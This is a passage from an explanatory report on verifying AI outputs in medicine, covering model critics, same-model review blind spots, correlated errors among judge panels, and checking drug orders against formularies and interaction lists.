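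Models that judge medical answers also do better on narrow questions than on broad ones. In one experiment that Genovese and colleagues describe, three experts labelled each of 1,080 machine-written answers to patients' questions, and five open-weight models judged the same answers. The models' average accuracy was 97.6% on whether an answer matched the scientific consensus and 95.4% on whether it contained inappropriate or incorrect content. It was 78.6% on how likely the answer was to cause harm, 70.0% on how serious the harm could be, and 68.2% on whether anything important was missing.

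Even the high figures need some caution because severe faults were rare, so a judge could score well by seldom reporting one. To check this, the researchers wrote 35 plausible answers that contradicted the scientific consensus, and the models recognised almost all of them. So there is fairly good evidence that a critic can spot a false medical statement, but weaker evidence that it can make the judgements the hospital's critic has to make about the sleeping tablet, such as how badly it could harm this patient and whether the plan leaves out a safer alternative.

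### A critic in Kenyan clinics

Even an accurate critic may not improve decisions, because people can ignore it or may already have caught the same errors. The most substantial evidence from practice comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. A person makes the decisions there, and a language model acts as the critic. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship, provide most of the care.

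Penda first tried explicit rules, building decision trees for some common conditions into its electronic records in 2019 and 2020 (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Together with other efforts to improve quality, these raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But the rules covered only a narrow range of problems, and clinicians still made many errors in taking histories, diagnosing and treating patients.

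Penda then built AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to review the clinician's notes whenever the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications. The model's instructions include local guidelines and examples of past judgements. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means the model has found no concern, yellow offers advice that the clinician may ignore, and red brings up a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision. In early tests, the model gave too many red warnings about gaps in patients' histories, so Penda made the threshold more lenient to keep clinicians from ignoring the alerts.

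Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. About half of the clinicians had AI Consult, and independent physicians looked for errors in the visit notes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer for every 14 visits. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking histories and 10% fewer in ordering tests.

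These improvements are large, but the physicians judged clinicians' notes and did not examine the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the records rather than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. When GPT-4.1 rated the same kind of visits, its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, well above the 13% in the physicians' ratings, which is a reason for caution about using models to measure other models' benefits.

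The benefit also depended on clinicians acting on the alerts. Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that they initially left more than 35% of the critical warnings unheeded. Two patients who died during the study might have survived if clinicians had followed the alerts. Visits with AI Consult also took longer, with a median of about 16 minutes compared with 13 without it.

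A later trial tested whether AI Consult helped patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and counted treatment failures, such as death or unresolved symptoms, within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

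The odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial could not establish a benefit. Such failures are rare in primary care, so any effect is hard to detect. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimated in WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference.

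Expert reviewers again rated the notes, including the diagnoses and treatment plans, more highly when clinicians had used the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly, treated high blood pressure or recognised malnutrition in children. This strengthens the suspicion that care improved less than the notes suggest. The trial showed no sign that the tool caused harm.

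The reviewers also assessed the model's advice in 1,000 red alerts. They considered 91.8% of it definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. This is far better than the drug-order example, where one flag in four was correct. The difference may be partly because errors were common. The reductions in Korom and colleagues' study imply that about a third of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error and more than half had a treatment error. The review covered only red alerts, so it does not measure how many dangerous decisions received a green mark.

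### A company's figure of over 90%

Developers sometimes publish much higher success rates for their own systems. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, describe a data-analysis product made by their company, Isotopes AI. Some agents plan and carry out the work, while critics review the code, charts and final output. Each critic can veto work in its own area and send it back. The company claims the system intercepts over 90% of errors before users see them.

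Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report success in 481 of 522 customer sessions, or 92.1%, but this includes 130 in which the critics asked for no changes. The critics intervened in the other 392, and 351 of those (89.5%) ended without the user rejecting the result, while 41 ended in rejection. The code and chart critics accounted for nearly all of these 351 sessions. The final critic caught problems in only 7 of the 48 sessions that remained.

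Neither percentage measures how often the critics were right, because nobody labelled the outputs independently. A user who failed to notice a wrong total would count as satisfied. The calculation also treats every objection as a real error, so a critic that rejected correct work and then approved the next version would add to the number of errors intercepted. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false rejections. To estimate how often the critics wrongly reject or wrongly accept work, the company would need people to label samples of both the rejected and the accepted versions.

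## Whether a critic makes different mistakes from the model it checks

A critic that misses 20% of unsafe orders in a test may miss many more in use, because the generator's mistakes are not a random sample of all possible mistakes. Suppose the hospital's generator combines the antibiotic with the blood thinner because it never learned that the two interact. A critic built on the same model has the same gap and will probably approve the combination, however often it rereads the orders. But if the generator had learned that sleeping tablets are risky after a fall and overlooked the falls in a long set of notes, a second reading by the same model might catch the mistake.

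A critic helps only where its errors differ from those of the model it checks. If the model produces 50 unsafe sets of orders, a critic that misses 20% of them lets 10 through, while one that shares most of the model's blind spots and misses 70% lets 35 through.

### Ways to make a review independent

Developers can separate a critic from the generator in at least three ways:

- With a fresh context, the critic starts a new conversation and does not see how the generator arrived at its output.
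- With a different model, the critic has different training and may know things that the generator does not.
- Without sight of earlier verdicts, each critic reaches its own conclusion before it can learn what another critic decided.

A system can have one of these and lack the others. When a model reviews its own output, for example, it can have a fresh context but not different training. Three critics from different developers have different training, but if they read one another's verdicts, the second and third may simply agree with the first.

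Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, draws similar distinctions and adds a fourth, that the reviewer should not be subordinate to the generator. In Song's earlier pilot, three agents acted in sequence as worker, verifier and director. The later agents could see the earlier agents' conclusions and only confirmed them.

Critics also differ from the models they check to varying degrees. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) distinguishes between a model checking its own answers, those of a larger or smaller model in the same family, and those of a model from another family. Even models from different developers learn from much of the same public text, so they may still make the same mistakes.

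### The same error in a model's own reply and in someone else's

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models treat an error differently when it appears to be their own. One version of each test put a wrong statement, such as "the answer is 3" for 1 + 1, in the user's message. The other put the same words in the model's own reply and let the model continue writing. A model that corrects the user but not its own reply must have the knowledge to correct the error but have failed to use it.

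Tsui measured this "blind spot" as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply / accuracy when it is in the user's message)

For example, if a model reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error is the user's and in 28 of 100 when it is the model's own, the blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average over 14 open-weight models was 64.5%, meaning that the models missed nearly two thirds of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the errors appeared to be someone else's. The gap appeared on both trivial questions and multi-step mathematics problems.

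The likely cause is the training data. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however", in the example replies that developers use for training. The typical reply contained none in ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and reasoning models showed little or no blind spot even without it. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to current reasoning models.

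Tsui's result with planted errors is also a poor guide to how often a fresh context would help a model catch its own mistakes, because the models might never have made those errors themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Presenting the work as someone else's seems to help a model use what it knows, but the models may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the errors they missed.

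A critic's task also differs from the one in these tests. The hospital would tell its critic to look for faults, while Tsui's models had to notice the error without being asked to check.

### What a fresh session adds

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tests fresh context more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work, a mix of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece then received five planted errors, 150 in all. The same model reviewed the work under four arrangements, with three runs of each.

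The table gives precision (the share of reported faults that matched a planted error), recall (the share of planted errors that the review found), and F1, which combines the two. All figures are percentages.

| Arrangement | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session, first review | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
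| Same session, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

Reviewing in a fresh session clearly worked better than reviewing a second time in the original session, where the model could see its first review. But it scored only 1.5 points higher than a single review in the original session, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives some support for hiding earlier verdicts from a reviewer, but little evidence that a fresh session alone helps much.

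Song originally reported a stronger result. Song then checked the records and found that 92% of the fault descriptions in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song excluded the run because those descriptions may not have come from the model. Including it would have made the fresh session appear significantly better than all three alternatives.

### Models that accept their own wrong answers

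Neither experiment shows whether a model is especially likely to accept the mistakes it makes naturally. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* with six small open-weight models that can read images. Each model answered questions about medical images from five collections, such as which organ an image shows or where an abnormality lies. The same model then received the image, question and answer in a fresh conversation and judged whether the answer was correct.

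The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average, from 46% for the strictest model to 92% for the most lenient. Because a lenient critic might accept any model's mistakes, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without telling it which model had written them. Their statistical analysis of the 122,364 judgements allowed for differences in how lenient the critics were and how convincing each model's errors were.

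Every model was still more likely to accept its own errors than comparable errors from other models. Jin and colleagues express the difference as an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of accepting an answer divided by the chance of rejecting it. The ratios ran from 2.32 to 8.53. A critic that accepts half of the comparable errors from other models would accept about 70% of its own at the lowest ratio and about 90% at the highest.

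The problem persisted even though these critics had a fresh context and did not know who had written the answers. A general preference for answers in their own style can't explain the whole effect. Jin and colleagues tested this by comparing equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The models favoured their own answers in both cases, but on average the preference was 7 percentage points stronger for wrong ones (95% confidence interval 2 to 12).

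In most cases, the model seems to have misread the image the same way twice, rather than being swayed as a critic by seeing the proposed answer. Jin and colleagues took 1,503 wrong answers and had the model solve each problem again without showing it the earlier answer. It reached the right answer in only 8% of cases. In 76% it repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it, and in the rest it made a different error or the result was unclear.

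#### Errors that survive five rounds of feedback

A loop of review and revision depends on the critic noticing errors. Jin and colleagues ran five rounds of such a loop, with the same model as generator and critic, and gave the critic's verdict and explanation back to the generator. Depending on the collection, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had been accepted by the critic. The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%.

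Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the loop must have introduced more errors than it corrected. If neither the generator nor the critic knew about the interaction between the antibiotic and the blood thinner, more rounds would give the hospital little protection against it. They might even do harm, since a doctor could reasonably take five rounds of review as a sign that the orders were safe.

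#### New evidence for the same model

Jin and colleagues reduced the problem without changing the model. Their method, MirageCheck, rechecks answers that the critic has accepted. The model first solves the problem again without seeing the accepted answer. A text-only call then compares the two answers and writes a narrow question that would settle the difference, such as whether a shadow lies to the left or right of the midline. A fresh call answers that question from the image, without access to either original answer. A final call decides which answer the observation supports, without being told which one the critic had accepted.

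MirageCheck reduced false acceptances to between 40% and 45%, depending on which of the paper's tables one averages, so it still accepts many wrong answers. False rejections roughly doubled, and on two of the collections the method needed about nine calls per answer. In the five-round loop, it kept average accuracy at 41.3%, close to its starting level, instead of letting the answers get worse.

A smaller experiment suggests that the relevance of the evidence matters more than its amount. Five models judged statements about whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. They were right in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when given the coordinate that answered the question, and 44% when given the other coordinate, which was equally accurate but irrelevant.

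*VeriHarness* (2026) gives similar reasons why same-model review can be useful. Comparing several attempts at a task can reveal disagreements. A critic can also focus on one claim, look up a source, repeat a calculation, and follow a checklist that people have written from past failures. In the hospital, a same-model critic that must find the patient's latest kidney test before approving a dose could catch mistakes that another general reading would miss.

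The experiment used small models, and in a sample comparison they accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones, so the 71.0% figure can't be used as an estimate for a leading model reading drug orders. The models' preference for their own errors is more likely to apply to other models, since it appeared in all six after adjusting for how lenient each one was.

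### A critic from another developer

If models tend to repeat their own mistakes, the obvious remedy is a critic from another developer. Song tested this in the second experiment, with the same 30 pieces of work and 150 planted errors. The experiment covered ten arrangements and 900 review sessions, including the earlier ones. The outside critics were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

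As single reviewers, the outside models were not reliably better than the generator's own model. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.3%, compared with 28.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 in a fresh session, a difference that chance could explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%, so a weak outside model may find fewer mistakes than the generator's own model would.

Song found more errors by combining a review by Claude with one by GPT-5.4 than by combining two by Claude. In the first run, a fresh review by Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and one by GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85, or 56.7%, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% between them. The difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 22.0.

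Even so, the two models' findings overlapped more than independent findings would. Claude found 37.3% of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 42.7%. If their findings had been independent, together they would be expected to find 37.3% + 42.7% − (37.3% × 42.7%), or about 64%. Together they found 56.7%, probably because some errors were easy for both models and others were hard for both.

The comparison also does not show whether the second reviewer helped because it was a different model or because it was good at finding errors. Song compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4 on the 29 pieces of work for which all the sessions had succeeded. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of 4.1 percentage points (confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). Much of the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being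 good at finding these errors.

There are several other reasons for caution:

- The 56.7% comes from one run. Across the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.
- Song could not check the Claude records against the model's raw output.
- A program matched the reported faults to the planted errors, and nobody audited its decisions by hand.
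- The work was in Korean, but in the first run 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews were in English. The program compared keywords with a Korean answer key, so it may have given Claude too little credit.

Song also reanalysed published results from ReaLMistake, an older collection of model errors. Reviews by two different models found only 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty answers than two reviews by the same model, and the confidence interval included zero. This doesn't support the main result, but it doesn't refute it either, because the models and the task were different.

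*Hard2Verify* (2025) also shows how hard it is to separate a critic's ability from its difference from the model it checks. It tested models as critics of answers to very difficult mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's answers, so Gemini's poor result on its own work may reflect errors that were hard to spot rather than a blind spot for its own mistakes. All three critics found it easier to catch the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models, and Sonnet could not identify the errors of the stronger two. A hospital that chose a weaker critic for variety could therefore catch fewer errors overall.

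A different model can also introduce new mistakes. Song's automatic classification attributed about 9% of the outside critics' false alarms to gaps in their knowledge. In most of these, the critic said that a real tool or feature did not exist. In the hospital, an outside critic might reject a drug that came onto the market after the critic's training ended.

### The effective number of judges

A panel of nine judges adds less protection over a single critic if the judges err on the same cases. The effective number of judges, which measures this loss, is the number of fully independent judges that would provide as much information as the actual panel.

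The calculation starts with the correlation between two judges' errors, which statisticians call the phi coefficient, φ. Give each judge a score of 1 for every wrong verdict and 0 for every right one, and φ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of scores. For two judges with the same error rate p, it is

φ = (share of cases on which both are wrong − p²) / (p(1 − p))

The correlation between two judges' errors, φ, is 0 if they are wrong together only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same cases. Suppose two critics each miss 20% of unsafe orders. If their errors were independent, both would miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. With φ = 0.391, both would miss 0.04 + 0.391 × 0.16, or about 10%.

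For a panel of k judges, let σ² be the variance of each judge's scores and φ the average correlation between pairs. The variance of the panel's average score is then

(1/k²) × (kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ²) = σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k

The average of n independent judges would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With a correlation of φ = 0.391, two judges are equivalent to 2/1.391 = 1.44 independent ones, and nine are equivalent to 9/4.128 = 2.18. Adding more judges cannot raise the effective number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The table shows how much a lower correlation would raise the effective number.

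| Judges on the panel | Effective number, φ = 0.391 | Effective number, φ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.78 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 3.46 |
| No limit | 2.56 | 5.00 |

The value 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people, and took the majority label as correct.

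All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Unanimous approval from a panel like this would be much weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

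Choosing judges from different developers barely helped. Two models from the same developer had only slightly more correlated errors than two from different developers, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Telling the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

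*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better figure for another panel, whose ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. By the formula above, that gives an average φ of about 0.21. Changing the model family, the style of instructions or the random starting point of training did not remove the shared errors.

Kohli's 2.18 can't be applied directly to a panel that reviews drug orders, because none of Kohli's four tests was a safety review. Three used language inference, where people often disagree about the right label, and the fourth asked judges to choose the better of two answers. The effective number stayed between about 2.0 and 2.5 across all four, which suggests that the problem is not limited to one set of questions. The formula also combines false acceptances and false rejections. A hospital would mainly need to know how often its critics miss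 the same unsafe orders, so it should calculate φ from unsafe orders alone.

### The case for a diverse panel

Panels became popular partly because of *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024). In Kohli's description of the paper, panels of smaller models from different developers outperformed single large judges across six datasets. The reasoning was that a majority vote cancels out each model's quirks.

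Kohli's results seem to contradict this, since the best single judge matched or beat the panel in every test. On one set of language-inference questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. Kohli explains that Verga and colleagues compared panels with the average judge. A panel can beat the average judge and still lose to the best one, because weaker judges with similar errors can outvote the strongest.

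On Kohli's main set of questions, the nine judges' individual accuracies average 67.5%, and the best judge scored 71.8%. The panel scored 72.0%, which is 4.5 percentage points better than the average judge but only 0.2 points better than the best. Adding a judge can also lower the panel's accuracy. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points.

A panel of judges is a sensible choice for a developer who can't tell which judge is best, because picking a single judge would, on average, give only the average judge's accuracy. Developers are often in this position, since Norman and colleagues found that a judge's rank on one benchmark was a poor guide to its rank on another. A developer with enough labelled examples from the actual task can identify the best judge and may do better using it alone.

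A hospital could use the same labelled examples to choose a second critic. It would collect unsafe orders that its own generator wrote, run each candidate critic on them, and record which orders it missed. The most useful second critic is the one that catches the most orders the best critic missed, at an acceptable rate of false alarms. It may come from another developer, or be the same model with a narrower task and better evidence.

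## How an output is checked against a reference database

A database check relies on records that people have compiled, so it can catch mistakes that the generator and all its critics share. Even if no model in the hospital's system has learned that the antibiotic interacts with the blood thinner, a program can find the pair in a list of interactions. But the program first has to work out which drugs the generator's text refers to, and it can make mistakes in that step or in the comparison.

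### From a medication order to a verdict

The program first splits the output into items that it can look up. It then converts each item to the standard name or identifier that the database uses. For a drug this is usually the active ingredient rather than the brand, and for a scholarly article it is an identifier such as a DOI rather than the title. The program retrieves the records that might match, compares the item with them, and marks it as supported, contradicted or not found.

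Suppose the hospital keeps two databases. Its formulary lists the drugs it uses and the dose range it allows for each, and its interaction list records pairs of drugs that are dangerous together. The program first checks the five orders for the 81-year-old woman against the formulary.

| Order as written | Standard form | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Levaquin 500 mg once a day | levofloxacin, 500 mg a day | Supported |
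| Paracetamol 1 g four times a day | paracetamol, 4 g a day | Supported |
| Warfrin 3 mg once a day | warfarin, 3 mg a day | Supported, after a spelling correction |
| Ramipril 5 mg once a day | ramipril, 5 mg a day | Supported |
| A new sleeping tablet, one at night | none | Not found |

Levaquin is a brand of the antibiotic levofloxacin, and the program finds it in a table of brand names. No record matches "warfrin", so the program looks for similar names and finds the blood thinner warfarin, which differs by one letter. The sleeping tablet came onto the market after the hospital last updated its formulary, and no name in the formulary is close enough to match.

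The program then checks the interaction list. The five drugs form ten pairs, but the program can look up only the six that don't involve the sleeping tablet. It finds a record for levofloxacin with warfarin, a combination that can cause bleeding, and none for the other five pairs. It could reasonably send the antibiotic back for revision and refer the sleeping tablet to a pharmacist.

If the program reported only "one interaction found", the doctor wouldn't know that it had never looked up four of the pairs. Without the spelling correction, the program could have looked up only three pairs and would have missed the dangerous one.

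### Splitting prose into claims

Medication orders already come as a list. Prose is harder to check because one sentence can contain several claims, some right and some wrong. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measured this in biographies written by language models. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it did not.

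Min and colleagues split each model-written biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and had people check every one against Wikipedia. The score, the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. These models are long out of date, but later systems still split a text and check each piece.

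SAFE, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024, checks claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. A language model splits the text into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense by itself, runs several searches and decides whether the results support it. This extends checking to subjects that no single database covers, but nobody curates the search results.

FActScore gives every fact equal weight, as does *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version. Equal weights can hide a serious fault, as can averaging the criteria of a rubric. A treatment plan with 39 correct facts and one tenfold overdose would score 97.5%. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, weights facts by risk instead.

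Recent tests suggest that language models split text into claims fairly accurately. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers. One claim misstated the original, and 13 (3.2%) made sense only with the surrounding text. A similar check in *VetScore* found faults in 11 of 120 passages (9%). Most were minor, such as a slight change of meaning or a passage that needed further splitting, and no claims were left out.

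A lost claim is the most dangerous fault because the program never looks it up, so it reports no problem. A check of 120 passages found none, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5% (the 95% upper limit, estimated as three divided by the sample size). Accuracy also depends on the kind of text. According to *Stick to What You Know* (2026), FActScore's splitting step, which Min and colleagues designed for biographies, performs poorly on general requests and often extracts claims that no outside source could verify.

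Splitting can also separate a claim from its context. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), a sentence about Albert Einstein yields the claim "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921". Nobody can check this without knowing who "he" is, so the system puts the name back. In a treatment plan, splitting might drop a condition, turning "give the sleeping tablet only if she has had no more falls" into "give the sleeping tablet". To guard against such losses, the version of splitting tested in *The Warrant Gap* (2026) requires every name, number, date and qualifier to appear in some fact, and the model then checks each fact again with the full claim in view.

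Splitting claims more finely can make checking less accurate. *AtomCite* (2026) describes a system that tests whether a cited page supports a claim. When its developers split each claim further and required every part to pass, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points, because errors on the parts add up. If a checker wrongly rejects 3% of true facts, it will reject about 11% of true claims that contain four facts (1 − 0.97⁴). Leaving a claim whole increases the risk of wrongly accepting it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that models often accepted a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.

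*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) helps reconcile these results. It found that splitting improves accuracy when each part has its own evidence and the verdicts on the parts are reliable. Otherwise, splitting can leave accuracy unchanged or reduce it. Medication orders suit splitting because the formulary has a separate record for each drug and dose.

### Matching names to records

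Most prescriptions give a brand name but not the active ingredient, according to *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of how well models read Indian prescriptions. A program therefore needs a rule for when two names mean the same drug. *RxScribe Bench* accepts another name, spelling or abbreviation for the same substance, a different salt of it, or a broader term that includes it. It does not accept a different drug of the same class. With a looser rule, a program might treat one blood thinner as another and look up the wrong interactions.

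Large pharmacies automate this step. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) describes MEDIC, a system for Amazon Pharmacy. MEDIC standardises the wording of a prescriber's directions, uses a small language model to extract the details, and then assembles the final directions with safety checks based on a medication catalogue.

*Nationwide analysis of medicine search behaviour and system performance* (Athauda-Arachchi, Athauda-Arachchi and Fernandopulle, 2026) reports how often names needed correcting in 1.49 million searches of MediVerify, Sri Lanka's public register of 11,933 approved medicines. The program ignored capital letters and punctuation and first looked for an exact match among the brand and generic names, which it found for about 85% of searches. For the rest, it looked for the name with the smallest edit distance,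 which is the number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. About 10% of searches were one edit away from a registered name, 3% were two edits away and 2% were three or more. About 1% found nothing.

Athauda-Arachchi and colleagues describe this as resolving more than 99% of searches, but they did not measure how often the closest name was the right drug. MediVerify accepts a match up to five edits away, which is enough to turn any five-letter name into any other. Some longer names also fall within that limit. Hydralazine, which treats high blood pressure, differs by three letters from hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. If a database contained only hydroxyzine, an order for hydralazine could match it, and the program would check the wrong drug instead of reporting no match. A person searching MediVerify can notice such a mistake, but an automatic check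 may run with nobody watching. It would be safer for the program to correct a name only when exactly one drug is very close, and otherwise to ask a pharmacist.

Exact matching avoids wrong matches but misses misspelt names. *MixRx* (2026) tested a lookup table of drug combinations, which was right every time when given correct names. It also recognised every synonym in PubChem, a public database of chemicals, but none that PubChem lacked. With misspelt names, exact matching was never right, and matching part of the name was right in 20% of cases.

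A language model is more flexible. *AskGLP1* (2026) applies one to patients' online accounts of GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. A search retrieves the ten closest terms from a standard medical dictionary, and the model chooses one or none. The model matched patients' reasons for taking the drugs correctly 81% of the time. This figure counts cases where the right term was missing from the ten as errors. Everyday phrases are probably harder to match than drug names. However, *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that models rely too heavily on the names of Chinese drugs when they identify ingredients from memory, which is a reason not to let them do so.

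### What "not found" means

A program may find no record because the item does not exist, the database is incomplete, or the program failed to match the name. FActScore does not separate these cases, because it labels a claim "not supported" whether Wikipedia contradicts it or leaves it out. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13. Another 7 counted as errors because Wikipedia would probably have mentioned the fact, such as an actor's part in a well-known film, if it were true. In 3 cases the annotators were wrong, for example because the fact appeared on a different page.

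The checking method in *Stick to What You Know* has a third label, "not known", for claims that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes. The paper leaves these claims out when it calculates the share that the evidence supports. That may be fair when comparing models, but if the hospital did the same, its report would omit the new sleeping tablet.

How much a missing record tells us depends on the database's coverage, the share of relevant true facts or known hazards that it contains. Take a register of real items first. Suppose that 5% of the items in a generator's outputs are invented and that the register contains a share c of the real ones. If an item is missing from the register, the chance that it is invented is

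0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − c))

The calculation for a list of hazards is different. Suppose that 5% of drug pairs are dangerous and that the list contains a share c of those and no safe pairs. If a pair is missing from the list, the chance that it is dangerous is

0.05 × (1 − c) / (0.05 × (1 − c) + 0.95)

| Coverage | Item missing from the register is invented | Pair missing from the hazard list is dangerous |
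|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 0.005% |
| 90% | 34% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 2.6% |
| 0% | 5% | 5% |

A missing record is strong evidence of invention only if the register is almost complete. At 90% coverage, a missing item is still more likely to be real than invented. A missing record in a hazard list is reassuring only if the hospital knows that the list's coverage is high for the drugs being checked. A list might cover 90% of dangerous pairs overall but none that involve a drug launched last month. For that drug, finding no record leaves the risk at 5%, the same as before the check.

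A real medicine can be missing from an official register because the register lists only approved products. Some of the unsuccessful MediVerify searches were for emergency contraceptives that Sri Lanka had not registered. Others were for mebendazole, a treatment for worms, which was either missing from the register or listed under another name. If the name is right, a product's absence from the register can show that Sri Lanka has not approved it, but not that a generator invented it.

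Developers can use a database as an allow-list, where the program accepts only what is listed, or as a list of known hazards, where it accepts anything not listed. Gaps in the two kinds of list cause opposite errors. If the hospital uses its formulary as an allow-list, the program rejects the new sleeping tablet even if it is suitable, but the doctor will notice and can ask the pharmacist to add it. If a dangerous pair of drugs is missing from the interaction list, the program accepts it, and the error may go unnoticed until a patient is harmed.

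An allow-list is therefore safer where people can compile one, but they rarely can for drug combinations. The 11,933 products in Sri Lanka's register form about 71 million pairs. Many products share an ingredient, so there are fewer distinct pairs, but still far too many to test each one. A hospital could sensibly use an allow-list for single drugs and a hazard list for pairs, and report a pair as unchecked if either drug is too new for the hazard list to cover.

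### Records that are out of date or do not apply

The verdict can be wrong even when the program finds the right record, because the record may be out of date. If a regulator lowers a drug's maximum dose and the hospital doesn't update its formulary, the program will accept doses between the new and old limits as "supported". *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* identifies evidence from the wrong date as a source of error when systems use web searches to check time-sensitive claims. A curated database can store the date each record was last reviewed, and the program can escalate an order when that date is too old.

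A record can also be current and accurate but not apply to the case. For example, the warning about levofloxacin and warfarin is a false rejection if the doctors have already made the combination safe. Some databases reduce this problem by attaching conditions to their records. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for traditional Chinese medicine that blocks 14 herbs only when the patient is pregnant. The agent also flags prescriptions for children under 14 and adults over 70 for human review, since a general rule is less likely to suit these patients.

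### Exact lookup and comparison by a language model

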